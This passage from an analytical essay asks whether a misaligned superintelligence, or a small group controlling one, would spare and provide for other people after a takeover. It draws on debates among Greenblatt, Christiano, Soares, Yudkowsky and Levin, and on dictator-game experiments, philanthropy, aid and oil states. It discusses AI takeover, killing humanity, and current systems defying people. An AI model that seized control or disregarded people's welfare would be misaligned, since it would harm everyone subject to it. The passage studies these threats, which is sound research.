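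A reader of Redwood Research's version was much more pessimistic and gave no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even slightly. The reader attributed most of that chance to trade with aliens and only about 1% to preferences the AI picked up in training. The reader argued that developers skilled enough to make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have been skilled enough to prevent the takeover. This is a reasonable objection to expecting kindness that developers create on purpose, but it is less convincing for the kindness Christiano describes, which might arise by accident from imitating people.

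Much of Greenblatt's estimate depends on trade with distant parties, which is weak support. Nobody has observed an alien, let alone one that would trade for humans, and acausal trade also depends on how an AI reasons about choices it could never discuss with the other side. Soares said that one version of the idea seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he looked at it closely. The idea could still be right, but someone who gives it little weight should think a takeover considerably deadlier than Greenblatt does.

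### What a slightly caring AI might do with people

Soares responded to Greenblatt's estimate on Twitter. He agreed that a misaligned superintelligence would at best leave people as something like zoo animals. But he expected any weak preference about humans to become distorted, and thought that existing people would probably not be the best way to satisfy it. He also doubted that an AI would sell copies of people to aliens, and noted that this kind of survival might be odd, since the aliens might wait billions of years before running a copy, or alter the person's mind first.

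He and Yudkowsky develop the point about distortion in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that an AI wants free people to get what they want, and would spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They think even this would probably go badly. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the moral values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals. Or it might put everyone's uploads into a simulation and leave them alone, so that the first person to master the system became a permanent dictator.

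Soares and Yudkowsky use these examples to show that an AI's preferences affect one another, not to predict its real preferences, which they expect to be stranger. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to remove whatever it disliked about people.

Most of these outcomes would horrify the people living through them, so an AI that asked those people first and respected their answers would avoid nearly all of these outcomes. Christiano made this reply to Soares in 2023, and it applies here too. People still disagree about how likely an AI is to care about people's own views of what it does to them. Another commenter on Soares's original post thought this fairly likely, because an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, much as a person can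 avoid stepping on a stranger's garden without loving the stranger. Such an AI could leave existing humans alone even if it had no desire for humans to exist. But Soares and Yudkowsky would object that even this kind of respect might not survive once an AI began to reflect on its values and modify itself.

### Whether a takeover would kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone

John Clark Levin, another writer on AI, criticised Greenblatt's estimate in 2026 for giving so much weight to futures in which some people die and many survive. Levin expects a superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or practically everyone. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill roughly half the passengers.

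He also doubts that billions of people would die passively as the Earth overheated. They would fight back, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids can keep most people alive during a disaster, but deaths may rise very quickly once they fail. This objection is strong if the AI is still vulnerable, but weaker if it is already so powerful that resistance hardly inconveniences it. Christiano had argued that an advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

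Levin's remaining argument is that an AI might not weigh gains and losses sensibly. He says that when current systems defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a confused or malicious persona, not because they have calculated carefully. A superintelligence that behaved like this might kill everyone even if it gained nothing and put itself at risk, so it would matter little that it would give up little by sparing them.

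Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone or leave only a tiny remnant in captivity, an 8% chance that it will kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it will kill fewer than 1%. He concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That figure follows if half of the population dies in the middle group and none of the futures in the 63% involve a takeover. But the second assumption excludes takeovers that leave nearly everyone alive, which is what should happen if a secure AI cares slightly about people and needs almost none of its resources to keep them alive. If even a quarter of the 63% were such takeovers, the average would fall from 89% to a little over 60%.

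## Whether weak concern wins any resources that have other uses

A controller who cares slightly about outsiders might still give them nothing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research assumed that an AI with a small motive to keep people alive would probably act on it. A commenter on LessWrong objected by comparing the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. If the two cost the same, the shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. The objection applies equally to a human controller who slightly wants to help outsiders but wants something else more.

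### Peaches, apples and galaxies

Suppose that an AI would lose one galaxy in a billion by preserving the Earth. That share is tiny, but a galaxy like ours has a hundred billion stars, and the AI could do a great deal with them. The commenter argued that a slight preference for saving the Earth would matter only if the AI got diminishing returns from all its other uses for galaxies, or liked variety for its own sake. Even a taste for variety might not be enough, just as someone whose tenth favourite fruit is apples may be happy to rotate among the first five and never buy an apple.

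The commenter also thought that a weak wish is less likely to be carried out in a long project than in a quick decision. An AI that had to answer at once might sometimes choose to preserve the Earth. If preserving it took many steps, the AI could switch at any of them to something it valued more. With an even chance of switching at each of 20 steps, it would finish about one time in a million.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much those resources could buy. He was not relying on diminishing returns or a liking for variety. He called the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference, which he agreed could be outweighed by something as vast as a galaxy. He also pointed out that people often care in the way he meant. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total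 wellbeing they produce, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

The commenter answered that this describes some human behaviour, and might describe a mind whose parts bargain with one another. But the commenter thought it seemed a poor fit for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for success. Another commenter thought Greenblatt was expecting AI to share the human failing of scope insensitivity, where people's concern hardly grows with the size of what is at stake. This commenter argued that an advanced AI would be unlikely to have this failing, because it would damage too many of the AI's other abilities. Greenblatt still thought it plausible that a superintelligence would have some preferences, perhaps very inhuman ones, that did not depend on exactly how big the cosmic endowment was.

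The commenters are right that an ordinary slight preference for something does not lead anyone to set aside a small share of the budget for it. Greenblatt conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep anyone alive. But someone who refuses to kill for a galaxy may do so because they think killing is wrong, not because of scope insensitivity, even if they know exactly how many stars the galaxy contains.

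### How the cost changes as the giver gets richer

Let R be everything a controller owns, and let c be the cost of a package that would let the outsiders live well. Let b be the satisfaction the controller would get from providing it. The controller will provide the package if b is greater than the satisfaction they could get by spending c on something else.

If the controller's other uses have linear returns, each unit of resources yields the same satisfaction, v, so the controller gives only if:

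b > v × c

R does not appear in this condition, so the controller's decision stays the same however rich they become. If satisfaction instead rises with the logarithm of resources, the controller loses:

ln(R) − ln(R − c) ≈ c / R

This shrinks towards zero as R grows, so any positive b is eventually large enough.

If c = 1, v = 1 and b = one millionth, the linear owner never gives, however much they own, while the logarithmic owner gives once R passes about a million. If the package is today's average living standard for everyone, then one unit is today's world output. A logarithmic owner of the whole economy would therefore start giving after the economy had grown about a millionfold.

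This difference is easy to miss when costs are given as percentages. A linear owner with a trillion units would give up only a trillionth of their total satisfaction by paying for the package, but helping would give them back only a millionth of that amount. Both fractions shrink equally as the owner gets richer, so the ratio between them never changes.

Returns can also diminish too slowly to help. The table keeps c at 1 and b at one millionth, and assumes that each owner values an extra unit equally when they have only one unit.

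| How the value of an extra unit changes with wealth | Cost of the gift in satisfaction | Wealth at which the owner gives |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (linear) | 1 | Never |
| Halves when wealth quadruples | About 1/√R | About a trillion |
| Halves when wealth doubles (logarithmic) | About 1/R | About a million |
| Falls to a quarter when wealth doubles | About 1/R² | About a thousand |

Most people want many things, and a single other linear want can be enough to prevent the gift. Suppose a controller has ordinary logarithmic wants and also a faint wish for monuments that yields two millionths of a unit of satisfaction per unit spent. Until the controller owns 500,000 units, comforts yield more than monuments, so the controller's spending doesn't reveal the wish. After that, every further unit goes on monuments. The gift yields only one millionth per unit, which is always less than monuments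 yield, so the controller never makes the gift. If the wish for monuments were a quarter as strong, the controller would start giving once R passed a million. Enormous wealth can therefore make the outcome depend on which of two faint wishes is stronger, and a person's behaviour today may reveal neither.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AI in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He argues that if training left an AI with a hundred different wants, there would probably be at least one that it could always satisfy a little better by using more energy. That one want would be enough to make it enclose the whole Sun.

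Greenblatt's kind of caring needs a different formula. Let x be the amount the controller gives away, and let ε (epsilon) be a small number that measures the strength of their concern. The controller chooses x to make this as large as possible:

ln(R − x) + ε ln(x)

At the best choice, moving one more unit from the controller to the outsiders brings no net gain, so 1/(R − x) = ε/x. Solving for x gives:

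x / R = ε / (1 + ε)

With ε at one millionth, the controller gives away just under a millionth of what they own, however much that is. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* derives a rule of this type by treating a person as two equal parts, one selfish and one altruistic, that bargain over a shared budget. It also suggests that many people today roughly follow such a rule, since they rarely give a larger share of their income after learning that charities achieve more per dollar than they had thought.

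This formula describes a person who gives a fixed share, but it does not show that controllers will be like that. The logarithm of x falls without limit as x approaches zero, so anyone whose preferences fit the formula would find giving nothing unbearable, whereas the shopper who ignores apples doesn't mind going without them.

A fixed share can also become very small if the controller cares about many things. One commenter suggested that an AI might care about a nearly endless list of other things as much as it cares about people. If a controller has N causes with the same weight, each receives a share of ε / (1 + Nε). If ε is one millionth, a million causes would halve the outsiders' share, and a billion causes would reduce it to about a billionth. Yudkowsky observes that even Bernard Arnault, if he spent $77 each on things chosen at random, would run out of money before he reached three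 billion of them. Human controllers probably have shorter lists, and other people would be near the top of most of them.

### Aims that more wealth does not satisfy

Rich people with even a weak wish to do good might eventually spend nearly everything on it, because selfish wants usually weaken faster than altruistic ones as they are satisfied. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the *Better Futures* series by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, accepts half of this hopeful argument. Most cosmic resources would probably go to whichever wants weaken most slowly, but those wants might not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, collect galaxies for their own sake, or build ever more shrines to themselves.

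In one of Forethought's examples, a dictator owns $100 trillion and can spend it on personal comforts, on simulations of themselves, or on new civilisations that everyone would value. The dictator gets diminishing returns from comforts and linear returns from the other two, and values a dollar's worth of simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar's worth of civilisations. The dictator spends $400 on comforts and the rest on simulations.

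Altruists can have linear aims too. A controller who wants to fill the universe with happy minds may care deeply about wellbeing and still see the outsiders as an inefficient way to produce it. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, the resources for one biological life could support around 10^23 digital minds. A controller who counted every mind equally would have a strong reason to use the resources for digital minds instead. Uploading the outsiders would remove most of the conflict, because an upload might need no more resources than any other digital mind, but many people would refuse to be uploaded.

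Religious and ideological projects vary in how much they conflict with outsiders' needs. A ruler who wanted as many temples as possible would want the stone and energy that outsiders use. One who wanted as many believers as possible would have a use for people, but might prefer to create new believers who never doubted. Some controllers might simply want their company or country to keep growing, and see any spending on outsiders as money they could have invested.

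It is hard to say how many people have aims like these. Few show much sign of them now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people who value resources on a cosmic scale tend to be unusually altruistic. They expect these aims to become more common once people have bought everything else they want and have superintelligent advisers to help them reflect on their values. Forethought adds that people with linear aims may end up owning most of the universe, because they are more willing to give up safe resources near Earth for a chance at larger ones far away. That prediction is speculative, but a controller who cared about people alive today could make a similar trade with the outsiders, giving up distant galaxies in return for control of the solar system, and both sides would be happier.

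Controllers could also split the bill, but a small group would gain little from this. If ten linear controllers agreed to pay equal parts of a package, each would pay a tenth of c and still get the full satisfaction, b, of seeing the outsiders live well. In general, N controllers would all prefer the deal to giving nothing if:

N × b > v × c

With b at one millionth and the other two at 1, there would have to be more than a million controllers. Forethought uses this kind of reasoning to argue for distributing power widely while letting governments tax people to fund goods that everyone values, since each person would otherwise prefer to let the others pay. A lone ruler would have nobody on Earth to share the cost with. Such a ruler might still help if they saw their choice as evidence of what similar rulers elsewhere in the universe would do, but few people make decisions that way.

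Trade offers more hope if the controllers want different things. *Convergence and Compromise* describes one group that wants a comfortable, fairly conventional utopia and another that wants as much happiness as possible. The first could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Outsiders could benefit from such a bargain only if at least one controller cared enough to ask for something on their behalf. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a small group is less likely than a large one to include people with the right moral views.

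### How a race raises the cost of giving

Even controllers who want only a comfortable life can have a use for all the resources they can get if they are racing one another. *On Eating the Sun* distinguishes a coordinated civilisation, which can act like a single agent and plan for the long term, from an uncoordinated one. In an uncoordinated civilisation, a human faction that fell slightly behind could lose nearly everything, which is the same danger Christiano saw for competing AIs.

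The size of the setback depends on when the giving starts. Suppose that two factions have equal economies, reinvest everything they do not give away and grow in proportion to what they reinvest. One of them begins paying for a package of fixed cost c every year, when its annual output is R. After enough growth, the generous faction's output compared with its rival's is:

1 − c / R

The package takes a smaller share of output each year, but the generous faction never makes up the growth it lost at the start. Providing the outsiders with a bare minimum from the first day, at 10% of output, would leave the faction 10% smaller than its rival. If output doubled every year, the faction would be about eight weeks behind. Waiting until the package took 0.1% of output would reduce the lag to about half a day, but the wait would last nearly seven years, and people cannot go that long without food.

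Whether eight weeks matters depends on how resources affect the chance of winning. If each side's chance were proportional to its resources, the generous faction's chance would fall from 50% to about 47%. If the larger side always won, the generous faction's chance would fall to zero. Real conflicts are somewhere in between, and a faction that did not know where its own conflict fell would have reason to be stingy. Greenblatt thinks competition between AIs would stop them from sparing people only if they failed to coordinate and sparing people took a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. The second condition is more likely to hold early on, when everyone's resources are small.

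Rivals could avoid the setback by all giving the same share. If both factions contributed 10% of their output to a common fund for the outsiders, neither would fall behind the other. Each would have to check that the other was contributing, and neither could let a third faction grow without contributing too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that groups with different values can benefit from bargaining instead of fighting for power, just as traders benefit from exchange. If fighting would destroy a fifth of everything, two equal factions could each expect to end up with 40% of the original total, compared with 50% from a peaceful split.

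Peace would help the outsiders most if the controllers had diminishing returns to resources, because they would no longer need every unit for the struggle and could soon spare some for others. Controllers with linear aims would return from building weapons to building monuments, and giving resources to outsiders would set back their aims as much as it would have before the race.

### Why a rule against harm might protect people

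Some people give almost nothing to charity but would refuse to kill a stranger for any amount of money. A controller who had a strict rule against killing would reject every plan that broke it before comparing the rest. The outsiders' survival would then not have to compete with monuments or digital minds for resources. The rule would protect them even if the controller had linear aims and hardly cared whether they were happy.

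A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the LessWrong post on which Christiano and Soares debated kindness, described a similar attitude to chickens. The commenter loathed factory farming and would have spent a large part of their own money to end it. But they had no wish to spend the universe's resources on chickens. They would not have minded a future without any, and would not have given up one happy person for any number of happy chickens. In the same discussion, Christiano made an exception to his view that people stop giving help that the recipients hate. He suggested that some utilitarians might "help" a weaker species in a way its members found as bad as murder.

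A reader on Redwood Research's site gave an example in which an AI's aversion to killing secures people's survival and nothing more, though the reader thought an AI was very unlikely to have such preferences. Suppose an AI loses one point for each person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to people and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing them. But it would never give people even one star, because it gains more by using the star itself.

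An aversion like this is weaker than a strict rule, because a large enough gain can outweigh it. If sparing people delayed the AI by a month and lost it a trillionth of the stars it could reach, the AI would spare them when the loss was a million stars out of 10^18, but kill them when it was 100 million out of 10^20. Both 10^18 and 10^20 are within the range that Bostrom and colleagues cite for the number of reachable stars.

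Even a strict rule leaves room for argument about what counts as harm. An AI might boil the oceans and move everyone into shelters without killing anybody. A human controller who owned all the farms might believe that letting people starve was not killing them. Outsiders would be safer if the controllers also had a rule against taking other people's property. Those who kept their land and tools could grow food and work for one another, even if the controllers bought nothing from them. People who had lived on wages and rented their homes would have much less property to protect.

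Neither rule would require controllers to share anything they gained. A controller with linear aims could obey both, leave the outsiders roughly as well off as they were before superintelligence, and use the galaxies for something else.

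## How much people give when giving is cheap

Premise 3 is that the controllers would care at least slightly about the outsiders. Economists have measured how much people care about strangers by watching them share small sums in laboratories. We can see what people do with much larger sums by looking at billionaires, aid donors and oil-rich governments.

### Sharing money with a stranger

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player, called the dictator, some money (often $10) and asks how much they want to share with a second player. The second player has to accept whatever the dictator gives, and the two usually never learn who the other is, so the dictator can keep everything without fear of revenge.

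*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of earlier experiments. The average dictator gave away about 28% of the money, and 36% of dictators gave nothing, according to the summary in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019). If ten controllers were as generous as ten randomly chosen dictators, the chance that all ten would give nothing would be about one in 27,000.

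Even the dictators who gave nothing may have been slightly altruistic. Experimenters often let people give only in steps, such as 50 cents out of $5, so someone willing to give a millionth of their money would look completely selfish. But some dictators may give only because the experimenter will find out if they don't. In two experiments where even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, the average gifts were only 9% and 15% of the money.

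Those two results appear in *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002), which mainly tested how people respond to the price of giving. (GARP is a test of whether a person's choices are consistent with one another.) The 176 participants, all from university economics courses, divided tokens that could be worth more to one player than to the other. Depending on the tokens' values, giving the other player a dollar cost the dictator between 25 cents and $4.

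| Cost to the dictator of giving the other player $1 | Average share of tokens given away |
|---|---|
| $4 | 8.5% |
| $3 | 20% |
| $2 | 21% |
| $1 | 17–24% |
| $0.50 | 30–32% |
| $0.33 | 32% |
| $0.25 | 37% |

People in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave more when giving was cheap, but 23% kept every token at every price. Another 14% always gave both players the same amount of money, and 6% gave each token to whoever would get more from it. Andreoni and Miller then put everyone else in the group they most resembled. By this looser count, 47% were selfish, 30% wanted equal payoffs, and 22% wanted the largest combined payoff.

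If the price of giving fell almost to zero, people in the last two groups would become very generous. Suppose that giving someone $1 costs the giver p dollars. A person who wants equality will spend a share p / (1 + p) of their money on the other player. If p were one millionth, that person would spend about a millionth of their money, and both players would end up equally rich. A person who wants the largest combined total would give away everything.

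For most goods, however, abundance does not reduce how much a controller loses by giving. In a larger economy, a controller who hands over a tonne of steel has more steel left, but still has one tonne less than before. The loss does fall almost to zero for things that machines can copy, such as films, software or the recipe for a drug, so outsiders are more likely to receive those than land or energy.

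Experiments with larger sums are more relevant to the argument that kindness would cost almost nothing. Larney and colleagues combined 18 comparisons between dictator games with smaller and larger stakes, and found that people gave away a slightly smaller share, by 0.14 standard deviations, when they had more to divide. If individual gifts typically differed from the average by about 25 percentage points, that would be a fall of three or four points.

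The larger sum was usually modest, with a median of $20. The share given seemed to fall further when the gap between the sums was wider, although 18 comparisons are too few to be sure. The fitted line predicts a fall of 0.44 standard deviations when one sum is 100 times the other. On the same assumption about how much gifts vary, that is about 11 percentage points, so the average gift might go from 28% of $10 ($2.80) to 17% of $1,000 ($170).

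Extending the line to a millionfold difference gives a fall of about 35 points, which is more than the entire average gift. That is too far beyond the data to be reliable. The line also could not distinguish giving nothing from giving one millionth, which after millionfold growth would be enough to keep everyone at today's average.

### When the dictator can also take

In the usual game, a dictator can do no worse than give nothing, but a controller could do far worse to the outsiders. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested what happens when people have a more selfish option. Both players got $5, and each dictator got another $5 to divide. Some dictators could only give, some could also take $1 from the other player, and some could take as much as $5. In a final version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

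| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave something | Average change in the other player's money |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | +$1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | +$0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding the option to take $1 halved the proportion of people who gave. List suggests that giving nothing feels shabby in the ordinary game because it is the most selfish choice available, and because the experimenter's question implies that dictators should give. Once they can also take money, they can keep their own $5 and still feel they behaved decently. Nicholas Bardsley had found a similar effect in an earlier experiment. Engel reported no significant effect from the option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann rechecked his analysis in 2014 and found that the option clearly reduced giving.

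These results weaken the case for premise 3 more than any others from the laboratory. Controllers who could enslave or kill the outsiders might think it generous to leave them alone, even if people without land or jobs then starved. If only 10% of people would give anything, the chance that ten random controllers include at least one giver drops to 65%, and some of the others would be takers.

Still, many dictators did not take all they could. When both players had earned their money, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took. A controller who behaved this way would respect other people's property but share nothing. People also give more to a charity than to an anonymous student, so controllers who saw the outsiders as needy might give more than these students did.

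### Choosing not to know

People also give less when they can avoid finding out whether their choice hurts someone. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, offered dictators a choice between $6 for themselves and $1 for the other player, or $5 each. When dictators knew both amounts, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, a coin toss had decided whether the $6 option left the other player with $1 or $5. Dictators could click a button to find out which, at no cost, but about half didn't. When the $6 option did leave the other player with $1, only 37% of dictators chose the equal split.

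Some of them might just have been too lazy to click, so *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) repeated the experiment with two folders, making it as much effort to stay ignorant as to find out. The proportion choosing the equal split fell from 78% to 22%, and every dictator who stayed ignorant took the $6. Only 27 people played the dictator, so the exact percentages mean little. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) gives a more reliable estimate from 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information automatically.

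A controller could stay ignorant even more easily. An obedient superintelligence could run the economy without mentioning what happened to people who owned nothing, and could keep distressing pictures off every screen the controller saw. But the controller would have to keep choosing ignorance for outsiders to stay in misery, since learning about their situation once might be enough to make the controller order the AI to look after them. The outsiders' chances would be better if the AI reported harm without being asked.

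### How an elite shares money

The people controlling a superintelligence would not be a random sample of university students. In *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite*, Raymond Fisman and three colleagues studied people somewhat closer to power. They tested 208 Yale Law School students between 2007 and 2013 and compared them with other Americans, according to *Economic Inequality*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. Two of the three most recent presidents at the time, and all nine Supreme Court justices, had graduated from law school at Yale or Harvard, according to Boston University.

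Fisman and his colleagues varied the price of giving, as Andreoni and Miller had done, to separate people who cared about equality from people who cared about efficiency, meaning the largest total for both players. Yale students favoured efficiency by about four to one and Berkeley undergraduates by about three to two, while American adults in general split evenly. The Yale students were also more selfish than the general public. Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans* reports similar results for people with graduate degrees and incomes above $100,000.

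A focus on efficiency could help or hurt the outsiders. People who care about the total benefit give generously when a small sacrifice helps someone else a lot, and a superintelligence would make many such sacrifices possible. But they lose interest in helping outsiders when their resources would do more good elsewhere, such as supporting digital minds. Law students are also very different from people who might seize control of an army of machines. The students had entered a competitive profession, but they had done so legally.

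### What billionaires give

Billionaires have far more money than they can spend on themselves, so they are a better test of what abundance does to generosity. In 2025 *Forbes* counted 3,028 of them, with about $16 trillion between them. The consultancy Bridgespan estimated that American families worth more than $500 million gave away about 1.2% of their assets in 2017. That is much less than they could expect their investments to earn, so most of them could give at this rate every year and still get richer.

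The very rich give away about 1.2% of their assets a year, which is 12,000 times the share needed to keep everyone at today's average after millionfold growth. But only part of that would reach people comparable to those outside the group controlling superintelligence. Wealthy donors give heavily to universities, hospitals and museums in their own countries, and only about 6% of American donations in 2024 went to international causes. If the very rich divided their gifts the same way, they would give about 0.07% of their assets a year to help foreigners, which is still 700 times the share needed.

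Individual donors differ widely from the average. MacKenzie Scott, who received a large stake in Amazon when she divorced its founder, has given away more than $26 billion since 2019. Bill Gates announced in 2025 that he would give away virtually all of his fortune within 20 years, much of it to fight disease in poor countries. A group of controllers that included either of them would probably not let the outsiders starve. But many other billionaires have made almost no traceable donations.

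Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010 to encourage the very rich to give more. Signers promise to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, but the promise is not legally binding. About 250 individuals and couples had signed by 2025, a small minority of the world's billionaires. That year the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, found that the original American signers who were still billionaires had become almost four times as rich since 2010, before adjusting for inflation. It judged that only eight of the 22 American signers who had died had kept the promise.

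Some living signers may still keep the pledge, and a donor who gives away 20% has broken it but given far more than slight altruism requires. About four-fifths of what the original signers gave went to private foundations, which can hold on to most of the money for decades. A controller might similarly make a sincere promise of lavish support but keep putting it off, and outsiders who needed food could not wait for a bequest.

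Billionaires have reasons to give that controllers would lack. A donor in the top American tax bracket can deduct gifts from taxable income, so giving away $1 may cost only about 63 cents. Large gifts also win gratitude and respectability, which matter more to someone who has to live with public opinion than to someone who controls everything the public can do.

### Why extreme poverty still exists

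The biggest difficulty for premise 3 is that rich people and governments could already end extreme poverty at a small cost, and have not done so. In *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2025), the economists Paul Niehaus, Joshua Blumenstock and three colleagues calculated how much money programmes would have to hand out if they had to estimate who was poor from facts such as household size or roof material. They estimated that reducing extreme poverty to 1% of the population in 23 countries, home to half of the world's poorest people, would cost about $170 billion a year. Doing the same worldwide would cost about $350 billion, or roughly 0.3% of world output.

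Billionaires could pay for this with about 2% of their wealth each year. The rich countries in the main group of aid donors could do so with a little over 0.5% of their national income. In 1970 the United Nations set them a target of 0.7% for all aid, and few have ever met it. In 2024 they gave $212 billion, or 0.33%, which also covered refugees living in the donor countries, help for Ukraine and much else besides extreme poverty.

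The United States, Britain, France and Germany then cut their aid budgets. The United States cancelled more than 80% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, in early 2025 and closed the agency that July. The OECD, which tracks aid spending, forecast in mid-2025 that total aid would fall by 9–17% that year, to about 0.3% of donors' national income or less. A study in *The Lancet* projected that the American cuts could lead to more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030.

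This is stronger evidence than anything from a laboratory. The donors are rich and mostly safe, the recipients can't vote in the donors' elections, and a gift does enormous good compared with its cost. The situation has also lasted for decades, so a hasty decision can't explain it. If people don't give half a per cent of their income to save millions of lives, it is natural to doubt that controllers would give even a millionth.

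Defenders of the argument can reply that kindness would be far cheaper for the controllers than it has been for anyone before. Ending extreme poverty today would take 0.3% of output, which is 3,000 times the share needed to keep the whole world at today's average after millionfold growth. Rich countries also give something today. If controllers gave outsiders 0.3% of output after 100-fold growth, everyone could live on 30% of today's average, which is enough to end extreme poverty but not lavish. After millionfold growth, even a thousandth of that share would let everyone live on three times today's average.

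History only partly supports this reply. Average incomes in the rich donor countries have roughly tripled since the early 1960s, and the number of extremely poor people has more than halved since 1990, so helping them has become much cheaper relative to the donors' income. Yet aid has fallen from about 0.5% of the donors' national income to about 0.3%, and growth has not led these countries to pay for ending the poverty that remains. The total amount of aid has still grown several times over after inflation, because the donors give a smaller share of a much larger income. The same pattern would be enough for the outsiders if the share the controllers gave fell more slowly than their wealth grew.

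A superintelligence would remove some of the reasons for the shortfall. Wars and corrupt officials can make it hard to send money to poor people, but a superintelligence could deliver food without government help. It would also know exactly who needed it. Niehaus and his colleagues found that targeting aid with imperfect information about who is poor costs 5.5 times as much as filling the gap between each person's income and the poverty line. With perfect information, ending extreme poverty today might therefore take only about 0.05% of world output.

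Donors are also badly informed about how much they give. In a 2025 poll by the health research organisation KFF, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid took 26% of the federal budget. The true figure was about 1%. Voters who overestimate aid this much may oppose it without being indifferent to the recipients. A controller could get the right figure from a superintelligence, but the officials who dismantled USAID could also have looked it up. Many of them objected to aid as wasteful or contrary to American interests, and the low cost of aid does not address those objections.

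US foreign aid also shows how much a few people can matter. President George W. Bush launched a programme against AIDS in poor countries in 2003, and the US government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. Two decades later, another administration stopped most of USAID's work within weeks. Neither decision made much difference to the average American's income. If a small group controlled all the world's resources, the fate of everyone else could depend just as heavily on who was in charge.

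### Three states that live on oil

Rulers who live on oil revenue are the closest parallel to controllers who do not need their subjects' labour. Hadshar compared how much Norway, the Gulf states and Equatorial Guinea rely on oil. These countries also differ greatly in how their people live. Qatar is a useful Gulf example because its citizens and migrant workers live so differently.

| Country | Output per person, 2024 | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | Who chooses the government |
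|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About $87,000 | About 2 | Voters |
| Qatar | Over $70,000 | About 5 | The ruling family |
| Equatorial Guinea | About $7,000 | About 70 | The president and his family |

Norway saves most of its oil money in a public fund worth around $2 trillion, which is more than $300,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The government can spend the fund's expected return, about 3% a year, on public services.

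Only a little over a tenth of Qatar's roughly 3 million residents are citizens. The state gives them free schooling and health care, well-paid government jobs and help with housing, and does not tax their incomes. Qatar could produce most of its gas without them, so they are the best real example of people who live lavishly on a ruler's wealth without having to work for it. But they have some hold over the ruling family, because they are tied to it by tribe and marriage, and an emir who impoverished them would have few other people to rely on at home.

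Migrants build Qatar's roads and clean its houses, but the minimum wage introduced in 2021 is 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, plus food and housing or an allowance for both. Qatar's total output is worth more than $500,000 per citizen. Raising every migrant's pay by $800 a year would take only about 1% of that output. Many migrants still earn more than they could at home, which is why they come. For years employers could stop them from changing jobs or leaving the country. Under pressure from trade unions and the UN's International Labour Organization, Qatar relaxed those rules before it hosted the 2022 World Cup.

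So the people whose work Qatar needs live much worse than the people it hardly needs. This counts against the theory that usefulness protects people, but it isn't very comforting for outsiders, because the rulers are generous to those they regard as their own and pay foreigners little more than it takes to attract them. A group that controlled superintelligence might likewise provide lavishly for people of its own country or religion and give everyone else very little, even though it would need neither group's work.

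President Teodoro Obiang had ruled Equatorial Guinea since a coup in 1979 when companies struck large amounts of oil there in the mid-1990s. By 2008 the country's output per person was higher than Poland's. Yet a household survey in 2006 found that about three-quarters of the population was poor, and the government spent only a few per cent of its budget on health and education. The Obiang family could have paid for a great many vaccinations with a tiny part of its fortune. In 2017 a French court convicted Obiang's son, who was also his vice-president, of embezzlement, and the French authorities later confiscated his mansion in Paris, worth about €100 million.

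The three countries already had very different institutions when the oil arrived. Norway had elected a parliament since 1814, and all adults could vote by 1913, more than 50 years before the first big discovery in 1969. It also had honest officials and a population used to paying taxes and asking where the money went. Equatorial Guinea had gone from Spanish rule to a dictator who killed or drove out perhaps a third of its people, and then to Obiang. In Qatar, one family had ruled since the nineteenth century, and it stayed in power with much more money to hand out.

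Botswana fits the same pattern. It held free elections before geologists found its first large diamond deposit in 1967, and it spent much of the diamond income on roads, schools and clinics. In 2006, the economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found that natural resources slow growth in countries with weak institutions but not in those with strong ones. Sudden wealth seems to strengthen whoever is already in charge, whether voters or a ruling family.

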